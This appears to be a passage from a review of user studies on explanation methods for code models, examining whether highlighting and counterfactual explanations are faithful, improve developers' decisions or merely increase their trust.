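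The survey measured faithfulness by asking whether the most intensely highlighted parts of the input were also the ones that mattered most to the output. Participants could only guess from the input and output, because they couldn't change the input and rerun the model. GPT-5-mini had the same limitation when it roughly matched FeatureSHAP at recognising irrelevant text, and people can be just as good at spotting what ought to matter. Participants' agreement therefore shows only that the highlighting is plausible.

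One question about usefulness was whether the highlighting would help participants accept, modify or reject the output. Their answers are predictions of their own behaviour, which may be wrong. Their comments were mixed. One participant said that seeing little emphasis on the code for regular expressions would lead to a better prompt. Another worried about mistakenly accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the others.

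That worry is reasonable because a low score is ambiguous. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that logs a name, with the requirement "limit names to 23 characters". If FeatureSHAP scores this requirement near zero, the generator may have ignored it, or it may have been likely to add a length check anyway, so that removing the requirement changes nothing. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The programmer has to read the code to find out which is true, and a survey of opinions can't show whether the highlighting makes her more or less likely to read it.

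### Better decisions or just more trust

Cito and colleagues did set a task with correct answers. Their three participants, from different teams at Facebook, examined 30 predictions, each with up to five counterfactual edits (small changes to the code that reverse the prediction). One model predicted whether a code change would slow the system down, and another whether its test plan needed a screenshot. The participants found 25 of the 30 explanations useful, nine of them very useful. Most of the rest contained edits that made no sense to a programmer, such as a call to a method the class doesn't have.

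The participants also judged whether each prediction was right, and they were correct in 26 of the 30 cases. There was no group without explanations, so the study doesn't show how well engineers would have done by reading the code alone. The score also depends on how many predictions were right. If the models had been right in 26 cases, a participant who trusted every prediction would have scored just as well. With 30 cases, the uncertainty range is about 70% to 95%, even if the cases are treated as independent.

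The participants thought aloud as they made their judgements. When a prediction was right, they said the explanation pointed to code they already suspected, though one noted that this could be confirmation bias. When a prediction was wrong, an unreasonable explanation was the strongest warning sign.

This strategy works if the model is usually right for good reasons and wrong for bad ones. It fails if a classifier flags `save_name` correctly but only because of the name `buf`. A faithful explanation would highlight `buf`, which the programmer would find absurd, so she would dismiss a real buffer overflow. An unfaithful explanation that highlighted `strcpy` would have led her to the right decision. In a harmless function, though, highlighting a safe call to `strcpy` might persuade her to accept a false alarm. Good decisions are therefore not evidence of faithfulness either, unless the study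 includes cases where the model is right for the wrong reason.

A study also has to report true and false alarms separately. These invented figures assume equal numbers of each.

| | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| With explanations | 90% | 60% | 65% |

The explanations have made the programmers trust the warnings more, but have not made them better at telling true alarms from false ones. In a study that used only true alarms, this added trust would look like a 20-point improvement. Adding a third group that sees highlighting copied from another function would show whether the content of an explanation matters or whether any highlighting makes a warning more convincing.

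The 2023 published version of the WheaCha study has the best design for measuring whether explanations help. The researchers asked users to identify faulty models, such as those trained on mislabelled data or those that had learned spurious correlations from biased data, and could mark the answers objectively. Users were far more accurate with WheaCha than with the four other methods tested: SIVAND, counterfactual edits, integrated gradients and SHAP.

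This is evidence that the form of an explanation affects what people can do with it. WheaCha returns a few tokens, while SHAP and integrated gradients return a ranking that the user has to interpret. A fault is easy to recognise if those few tokens are obviously irrelevant to the prediction. It would be harder if the model had learned something partly relevant, such as a tendency to flag short functions that call `strcpy`. The task also differs from an engineer's usual one, because recognising that a model is faulty doesn't tell her which of its warnings she can ignore.

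None of these studies directly measured whether people can predict a model's output on new code. In a simple test, participants would study explanations for some functions and then predict whether the classifier flags others, including edited versions of the same functions. Someone who understands that the classifier responds to the name `buf`, for example, should predict that renaming it removes the flag. Researchers could check every answer by running the classifier, so they wouldn't need to agree on what a good explanation looks like.

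### Agreement with human attention

In the CodeQ study, participants found the explanations informative and readable. But the reasons they gave themselves had little in common with the model's rationales, the sets of input tokens that CodeQ finds sufficient for a prediction. Khati and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = (number of items in both sets) / (number of items in either set)

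The average overlap score in the study was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. For comparison, two sets of ten items score 1/19, or 0.05, if they share one item, and 5/15, or 0.33, if they share five. Khati and colleagues interpret the averages as showing a fundamental gap between how people and models reason.

The overlap can be low for several other reasons. Another rationale for the same prediction might have matched the participants' answers better. People also leave out what they take for granted, such as line breaks and brackets, which a model needs in order to predict the next token. Two programmers might not agree much with each other either, so a score of 0.074 is best judged against the overlap between programmers.

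The difference between the tasks is equally hard to interpret, because the models, programming languages and categories all differ. For test generation, CodeQ sorts the input into broad parts of a Java class, such as fields, constructors and other methods. Overlap by chance is much higher when there are few categories. For example, two people who each pick three of six categories at random will have an average similarity of 0.37.

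A 2024 study of code summarisation compared SHAP scores with programmers' visual attention and found no statistically significant relationship between them. The model could have relied on different parts of the code than programmers looked at. But the SHAP scores may also be inaccurate, or visual attention may be a poor measure of importance. For example, a programmer may spend a long time looking at a confusing loop but base the summary on the function's name, which she read in a fraction of a second.

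Agreement with people can't measure an explanation's faithfulness, because faithfulness depends on the model. For example, a security engineer might consider `strcpy` the important part of `save_name` and agree with an explanation that highlights it, even if the model relied on other code.

| What the classifier responds to | What the explanation highlights | Agrees with the engineer | Faithful |
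|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | `strcpy` | Yes | Yes |
| `strcpy` | `buf` | No | No |
| `buf` | `strcpy` | Yes | No |
| `buf` | `buf` | No | Yes |

An explanation's agreement with engineers is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier uses the same evidence they do, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out. If the classifier has learned a shortcut, choosing the explainer that agrees best with people means choosing the one that fails to show the shortcut.

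In the FeatureSHAP study, Vitale and colleagues treat agreement with participants' judgement as a sign that an explanation is faithful. CodeQ's rationales would probably do badly by that standard, yet Khati and colleagues consider them faithful by design and blame the disagreement on the model. These positions can't both be right in general. Comparing explanations with human reasons becomes informative once an intervention has shown that the explanations are faithful, because a low overlap is then evidence about the model.

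### What people ask for

Cito and colleagues also consulted three software engineers before designing their method, and discussed about ten predictions with each. The engineers disliked edits that renamed a class in one place but not in others, and found edits at opposite ends of a long code change confusing. They initially wanted edits only in code they could act on, such as newly added lines. Further discussion showed that deleted and unchanged lines also affected the model's predictions, so the researchers allowed edits anywhere.

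There is less demand for explanations from the training data. A 2023 study interviewed ten practitioners about training data attribution, which was not well known among them and which none of them used. Developers considered the quality of the training data very important for performance, but relied mainly on their own experience to improve it. People who used models were open to seeing training examples as explanations but did not consider them a priority. The interviews were not specific to code, and they recorded expectations of a technique the participants hardly knew without testing how useful it would be to them.

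### Two comparisons that are missing

None of the studies described here gives the same users both an explanation from the training data and one from the model's internals. WheaCha comes closest, but the researchers did not compare its training examples with a description of what happens inside the network.

In a suitable experiment, researchers could deliberately make a classifier faulty, for example by labelling hundreds of harmless functions that call `strcpy` as vulnerable in its training data. Some users would see the training examples with the most influence on a false alarm. Others would see a description of an internal feature that responds to `strcpy` and the effect of switching it off. A control group would see random training examples with the same label. All participants would then predict which new functions the classifier flags and choose the change to the training data that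 would repair it. The researchers could check the predictions by running the classifier and the repairs by retraining it.

The two kinds of explanation may well help with different tasks. The internal feature should make it easier for a user to predict which new code the classifier will flag. Only the training examples let her see that the labels are wrong, though she may not guess how far the classifier generalises from them. A study in which each user tries both kinds would need two faulty classifiers and would have to vary the order, since a user who has found one fault will look for it again.

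The other missing comparison is between a readable classical model and a deep network with explanations. The tests of accuracy described earlier compare the models alone, but what matters to a team is how often a developer makes the right decision with a model's help. Suppose a decision tree is right in 75% of cases and developers catch a third of its errors, while a network is right in 80% of cases and developers catch only a tenth of its errors. If they never overrule a correct prediction, the results are

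tree: 75% + (1/3 × 25%) = 83%

network: 80% + (1/10 × 20%) = 82%

The less accurate model would lead to slightly better decisions. An experiment with real developers would also have to count the correct predictions they overrule and the time they spend, because this advantage could easily disappear if being able to read the tree leads them to second-guess it.
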